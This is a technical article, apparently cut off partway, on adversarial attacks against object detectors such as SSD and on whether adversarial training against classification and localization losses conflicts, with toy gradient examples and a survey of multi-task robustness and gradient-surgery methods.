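# Conflict Between Classification and Localization Robustness in Adversarially Trained Object Detectors

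## How a detector is trained, attacked and hardened

Object detection means finding every object of interest in an image and giving each one a class label and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars depend on neural networks that do this. Like other vision networks, detectors are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes that an attacker computes to cause errors. The usual defense is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training so that it learns from the attacked images. Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, which predict only a label. A detector must also predict a box, and an attacker can target either output. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) argued that the two kinds of attack pull training in different directions.

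### The detector and its two losses

Most experiments on this question use the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, introduced in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015). It is a one-stage detector, meaning it predicts labels and boxes in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies and refines each proposal.

SSD passes a 300 by 300 pixel image through a backbone, a convolutional network borrowed from image classification and extended with progressively smaller layers. Several of these layers output grids of features, with fine grids for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. Each grid cell has four or six default boxes of fixed position and shape, for a total of 8,732. For every default box, a classification head computes one score per class, including a background class, and a box head computes four offsets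 that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. With 20 object classes, the heads output 25 numbers per box, or 218,300 per image. The two heads have separate weights but share the backbone.

Nearly all of those boxes are background or duplicates, and a routine called non-maximum suppression thins them out. The standard version, as *Soft-NMS* (2017) describes it, sorts the boxes by score, keeps the top one, suppresses every other box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with those that remain. SSD first drops boxes that score below 0.01, then applies the routine class by class and keeps the best 200. The routine needs both heads because it uses scores to choose which box to keep and coordinates to find the overlapping boxes to suppress. An attacker who changes only the scores can therefore still spoil the final boxes, because a badly placed box with an inflated score will suppress a well-placed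 one. Training skips this step and applies the losses directly to the heads' outputs.

Each default box needs a training target, and for that one needs a measure of fit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together: 0 for boxes that don't touch, 1 for identical ones. SSD matches each annotated object to the default box with the highest IoU, and also to any other default box above 0.5. Matched boxes are positives and the rest are negatives. With *N* positives, the loss is

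$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{cls} + \alpha L_{loc}\right)$$

where Liu and colleagues settled on α = 1 by cross-validation. The classification loss is cross-entropy,

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in Pos} \log p_i(y_i) \; - \sum_{i \in Neg} \log p_i(\text{background})$$

with $p_i(y_i)$ the probability that the detector gives to the true class of box *i*. The localization loss, which some papers call the regression loss, compares the four predicted offsets $l_i$ with the four correct ones $g_i$:

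$$L_{loc} = \sum_{i \in Pos} \; \sum_{m \in \{x, y, w, h\}} s\left(l_i^m - g_i^m\right), \qquad s(d) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,d^2 & \text{if } |d| < 1 \\ |d| - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function *s* is the smooth L1 loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. According to *A Survey of Modern Object Detection Literature using Deep Learning* (2018), this avoids the exploding gradients that an earlier detector's squared error could cause when the targets were unbounded.

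The localization loss covers only the positives, while the classification loss also includes negatives (SSD keeps the hardest ones, at most three per positive). The losses also have no common unit, since one measures log-probabilities and the other box offsets. The weight α sets their relative importance when they are added together, and Liu and colleagues chose it for accuracy on ordinary images, without considering attacks.

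On ordinary images, the classification and localization tasks are compatible. Ross Girshick tested this in *Fast R-CNN* (2015), using a two-stage detector that combines a log loss for classes with a smooth L1 loss for boxes. Girshick trained three networks on both losses, turned off the box correction at test time, and compared them with versions trained on classification alone. The jointly trained networks scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher in detection accuracy. So if the losses do conflict in adversarial training, a shared backbone alone is a poor explanation.

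### How researchers score a detector

The standard metric is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, unless a higher-scoring box has already been matched to that object. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Computing both at successively lower score cut-offs gives a precision-recall curve for each class. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean over classes.

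This score combines classification and localization. A wrong label or a badly wrong box makes a detection incorrect, so a drop in mAP doesn't show which head failed. The score also tolerates large errors in box position. A perfect box shifted sideways by a third of its width still has an IoU of exactly 0.5. A stricter version averages the score over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On the MS-COCO dataset, Liu and colleagues' smaller model scores 23.2 by that measure, compared with 41.2 at the 0.5 threshold. Work on robustness has mostly used 0.5, so an attack on localization has to move a box a long way before it affects the score.

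Research in this area often uses two datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, and *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) follows the usual practice of training on 16,551 of its images and testing on 4,952. MS-COCO has 80 classes, with more objects and more classes per image than PASCAL VOC. The version used in that paper has 118,287 training images.

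Published scores for SSD on VOC vary even without an attack. Zhang and Wang report 72.1, Chen and colleagues report 75.2, and Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) report 77.5 in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. A gap of a few points between papers may come from the starting model alone, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

### Attacks

The attacker in these experiments knows the network's weights and may change every pixel a little. The perturbation budget ε sets how much. For a clean image *x*, the permitted images form a set, the ε-ball:

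$$S_x = \{\, z : |z_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{and} \ 0 \le z_j \le 255 \ \text{for every pixel value } j \,\}$$

The usual budget is 8. Zhang and Wang chose it because it is large enough to be a serious test but leaves the image reasonably like the original, though they concede that the changes are noticeable. A budget of only 2 cut the mAP of their undefended detector from about 72 to about 4.

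Within the ball the attacker looks for an image with a high loss. The quickest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct answer, and $\nabla_x L$ for the input gradient, the direction in pixel space that raises the loss fastest. Close to *x* the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by about the inner product of δ with the gradient. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, that product is largest when each entry is ε times the sign of the matching gradient entry, which is why the formula uses the sign. A 300 by 300 colour image has 270,000 entries, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large increase in the loss.

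FGSM takes a single step and trusts the linear picture all the way to the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_x}\left(x^t + \eta \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The operator Π moves any pixel outside the ball back to its boundary. "PGD-10" means ten such steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for trusting PGD as a test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. However, their networks classified small images, so the finding does not necessarily apply to detectors.

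Neither formula specifies what *L* has to be. For a detector there are three obvious choices, and they define the attacks that the rest of this subject turns on:

$$A_{cls}(x) = \arg\max_{z \in S_x} L_{cls}(z), \qquad A_{loc}(x) = \arg\max_{z \in S_x} L_{loc}(z), \qquad A_{sum}(x) = \arg\max_{z \in S_x} \left(L_{cls}(z) + L_{loc}(z)\right)$$

The first is the classification attack, the second is the localization attack, which some papers write as $A_{reg}$, and the third is the summed-loss attack. All three use the same procedure and differ only in the loss whose gradient supplies the signs. In practice, "arg max" stands for whatever image FGSM or PGD has reached after its last step, which is not guaranteed to be the true maximizer. The names describe the attacker's aim, and the damage may extend beyond it. A classification attack may also make the predicted boxes less accurate, because both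 tasks share a backbone.

Three further attacks turn up in results tables, mostly as tests that a defence did not train on:

- DAG (dense adversary generation), from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, assigns a wrong label to every candidate box and pushes the class scores towards it, for up to 150 steps.
- RAP (robust adversarial perturbation), from Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, targets the stage of a two-stage detector that proposes regions, with one loss term for the object-or-not score and another for the box shape.
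- CWA (class-wise attack), from Chen and colleagues, raises both losses after averaging them within each class, so that a class with many objects in the picture can't drown out the others.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) still tests on SSD and PASCAL VOC with the two single-loss attacks and DAG, although it limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Reusing the same setup makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence concerns a single architecture from 2015.

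### Adversarial training, with one loss and with two

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on attacked images. They gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and on handwritten digits the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea into the form that later work has adopted, a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{z \in S_x} L(\theta, z, y) \right)$$

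The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted image that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In code the two alternate. For each batch of images, the program runs FGSM or PGD against the current weights, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones, and takes an ordinary training step. The attack on the next batch starts afresh against the updated weights.

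This formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees that no image in the ball has a large loss, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. The guarantee holds for the loss that the inner step maximises, and only as far as the inner step finds the maximum.

For a classifier there is nothing to choose. It has one loss, the cross-entropy of its label, and attack and training both work on that. Chen and colleagues write the most direct extension to a detector, in which the sum takes the place of the single loss:

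$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,b)} \left( \max_{z \in S_x} \left( L_{cls}(\theta, z, y) + L_{loc}(\theta, z, b) \right) \right)$$

where *y* now stands for the labels and *b* for the boxes. If an image had one label and one box covering the whole of it, this would be the classifier's problem again, as Zhang and Wang observe. With real images the inner step has options. It can maximise the sum, or the classification loss alone, or the localization loss alone, while the outer step goes on minimising the sum in every case. A single-loss attack gives up the guarantee, because a detector can do well on every image that is worst for its labels and still do badly on some other image in the ball. The summed-loss attack keeps the guarantee on paper, but a few gradient steps have to serve two aims at once.

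The same data and budget can thus produce three different detectors, depending on which loss is used to generate the attack. Experiments must determine whether a detector hardened against $A_{cls}$ also withstands $A_{loc}$, whether the reverse holds, and whether training on the sum yields both kinds of robustness or a poor compromise between them.

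## What a conflict between the two losses would mean in theory

A paper that reports a conflict between classification and localization can mean any of three things:

- *Input disagreement*: the input gradients of the two losses point in different directions, so no single perturbation does the most damage to both tasks.
- *Weight disagreement*: the weight gradients point in opposing directions, so a training step that teaches the detector to resist one attack undoes some of what it learned from the other.
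- *Robustness trade-off*: past some point, a detector can gain robustness to one attack only by losing robustness to the other.

Only a robustness trade-off matters to someone who uses the detector. Input disagreement is the easiest of the three to measure, but a few small examples show that it is weak evidence of either weight disagreement or a trade-off.

### A four-pixel example

Take an image with four pixel values and a budget of ε = 1, and suppose that both losses are exactly linear inside the ε-ball. Let the input gradients be

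$$g_{cls} = (4, -3, 2, 1), \qquad g_{loc} = (1, 2, -1, 1)$$

The inner product of the two gradients is 4 − 6 − 2 + 1 = −3, and their lengths are √30 and √7, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.21. Gradients are usually said to conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other loss. Each attack moves every pixel by 1 in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient, as FGSM does, and the inner product of that move with each gradient gives the change in the corresponding loss.

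| Perturbation | δ | Change in classification loss | Change in localization loss | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_{cls}$ | (1, −1, 1, 1) | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| $A_{loc}$ | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Brighten every pixel | (1, 1, 1, 1) | +4 | +3 | +7 |

The classification attack slightly improves localization, and the localization attack does not change the classification loss. No single perturbation raises the classification loss by 10 and the localization loss by 5. But an attacker can still harm both tasks at once by brightening every pixel, which raises both losses.

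The cosine is also a rough guide to whether an attack on one task harms the other, because FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's entries. With five pixels and gradients (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (−3, 1, 1, 1, 1), the cosine is −0.38, a stronger conflict than before. Yet each sign attack raises the other task's loss by 1, because the gradients have opposite signs at only one of the five pixels.

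The summed-loss attack depends on the relative lengths of the two gradients as well as their directions. In the four-pixel example, the summed gradient is (5, −1, 1, 2), which has the same signs as the classification gradient. The summed-loss attack is therefore identical to $A_{cls}$, and it lowers the localization loss that it is supposed to raise. If the localization loss is given a weight of 4, the summed gradient becomes (8, 5, −2, 5), and the attack is identical to $A_{loc}$. The cosine is still −0.21, and the two single-task attacks stay the same because scaling a gradient by a positive number changes none of its signs. But the classification gradient, which was about twice as long as the localization gradient, is now about half as long.

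This is magnitude imbalance. If a summed-loss attack on a real detector behaves like a classification attack, the reason may be that the two losses have different scales. A different weight would then correct the imbalance without changing the disagreement in direction. In this example, for weights between 1.5 and 2, the summed-loss attack is the uniform brightening, which harms both tasks.

### What the summed-loss attack already covers

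Zhang and Wang's remedy for the conflict is worse-of-two selection, in which the training program crafts $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ for an image and trains on whichever gives the higher total loss. It might seem that this produces a stronger adversary than attacking the sum directly. If the attacks are solved exactly, it can't. Write *L* for the total loss. By definition, $A_{sum}(x)$ has the highest total loss of any image in the ball $S_x$. The two single-task attacks are also images in that ball, so

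$$L(A_{sum}(x)) \;\ge\; \max\{\, L(A_{cls}(x)),\; L(A_{loc}(x)) \,\}$$

The right-hand side is the total loss of the image that worse-of-two selection picks. The inequality holds for any weighting of the losses if the attack and the selection use the same weighting. With equal weights, the four-pixel example gives equality, because both methods choose $A_{cls}$. With a weight of 1.75 on localization, $A_{cls}$ adds 8.25 to the total and $A_{loc}$ adds 8.75, so worse-of-two selection picks $A_{loc}$, while the summed-loss attack finds the uniform brightening, which adds 9.25.

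So worse-of-two selection trains on an adversary that is no stronger by the measure it uses to select. If it nevertheless produces a better detector, something else must explain the gain. There are at least three candidates:

- Real attacks are inexact. A few gradient steps on the sum may stop at an image with a lower total loss than the same number of steps on one loss would reach. This requires curvature, since a single FGSM step is exact when the loss is linear throughout the ball.
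- The training images may be more varied. If classification dominates the sum, a summed-loss attack rarely produces an image that is extreme for localization, whereas worse-of-two selection may produce some.
- Researchers judge the result by mAP, and the adversary with the highest total loss need not be the one that teaches the detector most about mAP.

The guarantee on the summed loss also covers each of its parts, because cross-entropy and smooth L1 are never negative. The localization loss on any image in the ball is therefore at most $L(A_{sum}(x))$. When the losses are imbalanced in magnitude and classification accounts for most of the total, this bound on the localization loss is too high to constrain it much.

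### From pixels to weights, and from weights to robustness

Input gradients can disagree without the weight gradients disagreeing, as a toy detector shows. Its losses are $L_{cls} = a \cdot x$ and $L_{loc} = b \cdot x$, with separate weight vectors *a* and *b*. The input gradients are *a* and *b*, which we take to be the two vectors of the four-pixel example, with cosine −0.21. At an image *z*, the gradient of the total loss with respect to each weight vector is *z*. If every pixel of the clean image is 100, the classification attack produces (101, 99, 101, 101) and the localization attack produces (101, 101, 99, 101). The weight gradients at these two images have a cosine of 0.9999, so a training step on either image lowers the total loss on the other almost as much.

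One could object that this detector has no shared backbone, which is where one would expect a conflict to arise. So let both tasks read a shared layer $h = Wx$, and let *p* and *q* be the gradients of the two losses with respect to *h*. Then

$$\langle \nabla_x L_{cls}, \nabla_x L_{loc} \rangle = p^\top W W^\top q, \qquad \langle \nabla_W L_{cls}, \nabla_W L_{loc} \rangle = (p^\top q)\,\|x\|^2$$

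Only the first expression contains the matrix *W*, so the two can have opposite signs. Suppose *W* triples the second pixel and leaves the first unchanged, with *p* = (2, 1) and *q* = (1, −1). The inner product of the input gradients is then −7, while that of the weight gradients is positive. If *W* triples the first pixel instead and *p* = (1, 2), the input gradients agree, with an inner product of 7, but the weight gradients conflict.

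That comparison concerns two losses on one image, whereas adversarial training compares the total loss on two attacked versions of an image. There is a further reason to expect the gradients to agree in this case. Both versions lie within ε of the same clean image, so for a small enough budget the total loss has nearly the same weight gradient at each. The gradients can oppose each other only if the budget is large enough to change them substantially, or if the weight gradient is already close to zero, as it may be late in training. A budget of 8 may well be large enough, given that a budget of 2 severely degrades an undefended detector.

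Weight disagreement, in turn, does not imply a robustness trade-off. Let a network have two weights, and let its losses under the two attacks be

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$$

At θ = (1, −2), the gradients of the two losses are (1, 0) and (−1, −1). They conflict because their inner product is −1. But both losses are zero at θ = (0, 0), and ordinary gradient descent on their sum converges to that point, so gradients can conflict during training even when both losses can reach zero together.

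Conflict at the end of training is more informative. Where the sum of two losses is at a minimum, their gradients add up to zero, so either both are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. If they are opposed, no small change to the network's weights can lower one loss without raising the other. This applies only to the training images, whereas robustness depends on how the detector performs on new ones.

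### Joint attacks on networks with several tasks

Many vision networks other than detectors have several outputs on one backbone, and there researchers have treated input disagreement as a source of protection. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, took a network with *M* tasks, averaged the task losses, and asked how far a small perturbation can raise the average. To first order, the answer is proportional to the length of the averaged input gradient. They assumed that the gradients $r_i$ of the individual tasks have zero mean and the same distribution. Let ρ be the covariance of two tasks' gradients divided by their common variance, averaged over all pairs of tasks. Their result then says that the network's vulnerability scales with

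$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\,\rho}{M}}$$

For two tasks this is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. It equals 1 for identical tasks, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 0 for tasks whose gradients are exact opposites. On this view, the less the tasks agree, the more their input gradients cancel, and the harder it is for an attacker to damage both.

The theorem has limits that matter for detectors. It concerns the average of the losses, while detectors use the sum. For two unrelated tasks, an attacker can do 1.41 times as much damage to the sum as to a single task's loss, so adding a task still increases the total damage. The theorem also assumes equal distributions, which excludes magnitude imbalance between the gradients. If one gradient is far longer than the other, their sum is nearly equal to the longer one, and the angle between them makes little difference. Cancellation also gives no protection against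 an attacker who targets only one task. Mao and colleagues note that a single-task attack does more damage to its target than a joint attack does.

The experiments used networks with up to 11 tasks and two datasets, Cityscapes (street scenes) and Taskonomy (indoor scenes). When the attacker targeted every task, training on several tasks improved segmentation, the labelling of each pixel, by up to 7 points. When the attacker targeted only the main task, the gain was still up to 6 points. Cancellation can't explain the second gain, because there is nothing to cancel in a single-task attack. Training on several tasks must also have changed the shared features.

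*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 935 combinations of tasks from Taskonomy. It confirmed the benefit when the limit was on the overall length of the perturbation (the L2 norm), which is the case the theorem covers. Extra tasks did not reliably help when the limit was on the change to each pixel (the L∞ norm), and the benefit was also unreliable at budgets above 4. With larger backbones, 80% of the multi-task networks were *more* vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts. Research on detectors mostly uses a per-pixel budget of 8, where the protection was unreliable.

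Their alternative account makes the number of tasks matter less than how fragile each task is. They bounded the rise in vulnerability when one more task joins those under attack. With equal weights the rise is at most

$$\varepsilon \left( \mathbb{E}\,\|r_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N} \mathbb{E}\,\|r_i\| \right)$$

that is, the budget times the gradient length of the new task plus that of the most fragile existing one. Since this is only an upper limit, it does not prove that adding a fragile task will do harm. In their experiments, though, vulnerability rose most when segmentation joined the set, and it made little difference how many tasks were there already.

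Ghamizi and colleagues also tried tuning the loss weights as a defense. For a network that estimates depth with segmentation as a second task, a 25-step PGD attack increased the depth error by 5.74 times its clean value with equal weights, but by only 1.25 times with tuned weights. Under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, the increase was 17.17 times with equal weights and 18.27 times with tuned weights, so tuning had appeared to help only because the first attack was weak. They obtained a similar result with their own attack, which rebalances the tasks' gradients at every step. The four-pixel example suggests how this can happen, since changing the weights may divert a summed-loss attack from one task to the other without making the first task any more robust.

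Well-chosen auxiliary tasks can still be useful. *GAT: Guided Adversarial Training with Pareto-optimal Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) combines adversarial training with selected auxiliary tasks and reports 56.21% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image classification dataset, ahead of eight other methods.

How much the gradients of different vision tasks disagree seems to depend on the backbone. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked the summed loss of a Faster R-CNN detector on driving images, then ran separate segmentation networks on the attacked images. The mAP fell from 19.8 to 1.5 for a network with the same type of backbone as the detector, and from 21.0 to 9.4 for one with a different type. The attack evidently harmed a task it had not targeted. However, the attack budget was 16, twice the usual, and these segmentation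 networks also predict classes and positions, so the two tasks already had a lot in common.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, looked for perturbations that stop two different kinds of image generator from editing a photograph. They report that the two input gradients are nearly orthogonal, and they attribute the failure of joint perturbations to "destructive interference". But orthogonal gradients don't imply a conflict between the losses. To first order, a step along one gradient leaves the other loss unchanged, and a step along their sum raises both. Orthogonality does make joint perturbations less efficient. If the gradients have equal length and the overall length of the perturbation is limited, the best joint perturbation achieves 71% of the maximum increase in each loss.

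### Training against several kinds of attack

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a robustness trade-off for a constructed classification problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature usually equals the label, and *d* other features are each weakly correlated with it. An attacker who may change every feature a little can reverse all the weak correlations but can't overturn the strong one. An attacker with a limit on the total change (the L1 norm) can use all of it on the strong feature, but then can't change the others. A classifier can therefore resist either attacker only by relying on the features that the other can corrupt. The paper proves that every classifier has an average error of at least one half across these two attacks, which is no better than always guessing the same label.

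They then trained networks against two attacks at once, in two ways. The "average" strategy trains on both attacked versions of each image, and the "max" strategy only on the one with the higher loss. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Training attack | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under L1 attack | Accuracy under the worse attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
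| L1 only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, max | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on both attacks is clearly better overall than training on one, but the resulting model scores a few points lower on each attack than a model trained only on that attack. The choice between "average" and "max" matters much less. When the second attack was a rotation and shift of the image, "max" scored 65.7 and "average" 65.2 under the worse attack. Each of these figures comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

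The "max" strategy resembles worse-of-two selection only superficially. Tramèr and Boneh had one loss and two different sets of permitted images, and neither attack could search the other's set, so taking the worse of the two was a natural way to cover both sets. A detector has one set of permitted images and two losses, and the summed-loss attack already searches the whole set. Tramèr and Boneh's proof of a trade-off also depends on the difference between the sets, so it doesn't carry over to $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$.

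Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks both reached 100% accuracy on the training data and fell short of the specialists only on new images, so a robustness trade-off can exist even when training succeeds completely. They suggest that the networks memorized examples because they could not find features that were robust to both attacks. Measuring conflicting gradients might not reveal this. They also tested attacks that blend the two kinds of perturbation, which reduced the accuracy of the network trained with "max" on noise and rotations from 65.7% to 56.0%. A detector trained against $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ could have a similar gap, because many permitted images, like the uniformly brightened one in the four-pixel example, are the worst case for neither task.

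*TaFD* (threat-aware frequency decoupling; Xie, He and Fang, 2026) studied the trade-off between robustness to two very different attacks on image classifiers, pixel noise and colour shifts. Its theorem concerns the input gradient *g* of a single loss. Suppose the classifier can do its job only if $g \cdot u \ge C$, where *u* is a direction that matters for the task and *C* is a positive margin. In the Euclidean case, the shortest gradient that meets this condition has length $C/\|u\|$. To be completely insensitive to colour, the classifier also needs *g* to have no component in the subspace *V* of small colour changes. The shortest gradient that meets both conditions has length $C/\text{dist}(u, V)$, where dist is the distance from *u* to *V*. This is longer whenever *u* is partly, but not wholly, a colour direction. If *u* is at 45 degrees to *V*, the gradient is 41% longer, and a longer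 input gradient makes the classifier more vulnerable to pixel noise.

The argument is sound, but it assumes complete insensitivity to colour. It also has no obvious counterpart for detectors, where the perturbations for both attacks are drawn from the same ball. In the experiments, the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to colour attacks was severe. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, one existing joint training method had 25.5% accuracy under pixel noise and 2.9% under a colour attack, while another had 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under the colour attack. The TaFD network predicts the type of attack from the frequencies in the image, then processes the image with convolution weights reserved for that type. It scored 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under the colour attack. It averaged 31.9% over seven attacks, against 25.6% for the next best method, and came first in five of the six main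 settings.

When the network was reduced to a single pathway for all images and did not predict the attack type, the average was 26.0%. With separate weights for each attack type but no frequency processing, it was 29.4%. Separate weights therefore account for more than half of the improvement, as one would expect if noise and colour attacks pull shared weights in different directions. It is doubtful that the same approach could help a detector. Pixel noise and colour shifts leave different traces in the frequency spectrum, but $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ are both pixel noise from the same procedure and may be hard to tell apart.

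The same experiments include an example of the cancellation that Mao and colleagues described. An attacker who tried to fool both the classifier and the component that predicts the attack type reduced accuracy no more than one who tried to fool only the classifier. Xie, He and Fang attribute this partly to a conflict between the gradients of the two aims.

### Changing the training step

If the weight gradients do conflict, one could alter them before each training step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed the best-known way of doing this, and they were careful about when it should help. They define conflict by the angle φ between two gradients, as cos φ < 0, and measure magnitude separately, by

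$$\Phi(g_1, g_2) = \frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. Conflict is "not detrimental" on its own, they write. They expect harm when it coincides with a large difference in length and with high curvature, because the step then overestimates the gain on the dominant task and underestimates the loss on the other.

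Suppose that the two vectors of the four-pixel example were weight gradients. A plain training step goes against their sum, (5, −1, 1, 2). The sum has an inner product of 27 with the classification gradient and 4 with the localization gradient, so a small step lowers both losses in spite of the conflict. In general, a small step against the sum lowers both losses whenever

$$\cos\varphi > -\frac{\|g_{short}\|}{\|g_{long}\|}$$

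In the example, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.21, which is above the threshold of −0.48, so a small step against their sum still lowers both losses. A paper that reports only the share of training steps with a negative cosine therefore omits the gradients' relative lengths, which are also needed to determine whether a step raises either loss. If the gradients have equal length, a small step against their sum never raises either loss, whatever the angle between them.

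The method of Yu and colleagues, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), leaves the gradients alone when they agree. When they conflict, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

$$g_{cls}' = g_{cls} - \frac{g_{cls} \cdot g_{loc}}{\|g_{loc}\|^2}\, g_{loc}, \qquad g_{loc}' = g_{loc} - \frac{g_{loc} \cdot g_{cls}}{\|g_{cls}\|^2}\, g_{cls}$$

The step then goes against the sum of the corrected gradients. For convex losses and a small enough step size, they proved that this converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, which may not be the minimum. A second theorem shows that one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss more than one plain step when the cosine is at most −Φ, the curvature is high, and the step is large. In the example Φ is 0.78, so a cosine of −0.21 is far from meeting the first condition.

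An older approach, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for a direction that lowers every loss. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes how each step finds the weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ shortest, then moves against that gradient. If the shortest combination has length zero, no direction lowers all the losses, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise the step lowers every loss. With two gradients, the shortest combination is the point nearest to the origin on the line segment between them. Practical versions rescale the gradients first, which changes the weights.

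The table below compares the three methods when applied to the example without rescaling. The last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit of step length, for a very small step.

| Method | Weight on localization relative to classification | Fall in classification loss | Fall in localization loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.0 | 4.85 | 0.72 |
| PCGrad | 1.3 | 4.48 | 1.04 |
| MGDA | 3.3 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

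With only two losses, PCGrad and MGDA both amount to choosing a new loss weight at each step. A fixed weight, tuned once, is an obvious alternative, and the evidence favours it. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with the plain sum on common supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks. None of the specialized methods consistently did better than the plain sum when it was combined with ordinary regularization and stabilization techniques. On a two-task digit recognition problem with ten runs per method, the confidence intervals overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the specialized methods work partly as regularizers, which reduce overfitting. They also point out that several earlier papers reported results on validation data, which makes it easier to overfit. Most of the specialized methods also take more memory and time because they need a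 separate gradient for every task.

A concurrent review by Xin and colleagues, which Kurin and colleagues summarize, argues that a plain weighted sum can match the specialized methods if its weights are tuned. Both comparisons concern multi-task training in general, so they don't settle the matter for adversarial training. Even so, they imply that a method claiming to resolve a conflict between classification and localization should beat a sum with a well-chosen weight.

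Weight disagreement is more common in some kinds of network than in others. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the gradients of different data sources while training language models. In a one-billion-parameter model trained on text in six languages, the cosine between the gradients of two languages rarely fell below −0.1. In a smaller model trained on English text from six domains, it was mostly positive. PCGrad performed about as well there as mixing the data, since there was little conflict to correct. Citing earlier work, they describe gradient conflict as common in multi-task vision networks. A detector is a vision network, but joint training on clean images improves its accuracy, so neither the language-model findings nor the earlier vision findings show how its gradients will behave under attack.

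## Measurements of the two gradients and of attacks that cross tasks

Zhang and Wang made the first direct measurements of the classification and localization losses under attack. They tested whether an attack on one task harms the other, plotted the two input gradients against each other, and mapped the attacks on a single image. Later researchers compared how much each loss rises under attack, and Choi and Tian added a third loss.

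### Attacks on one task harm the other

Zhang and Wang took an SSD trained on clean images and attacked it with a single gradient step at a budget of 8, using either the classification loss or the localization loss. Since mAP combines the two tasks, they scored each task separately. For the default boxes that overlap an annotated object with an IoU above 0.5, they computed the share of correct labels, ignoring position, and the mean IoU between predicted and true boxes, ignoring the label. Default boxes have fixed positions, so an attack can't change which of them are scored.

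Each attack lowered both scores. The classification attack made the boxes less accurate, and the localization attack made the labels less accurate.

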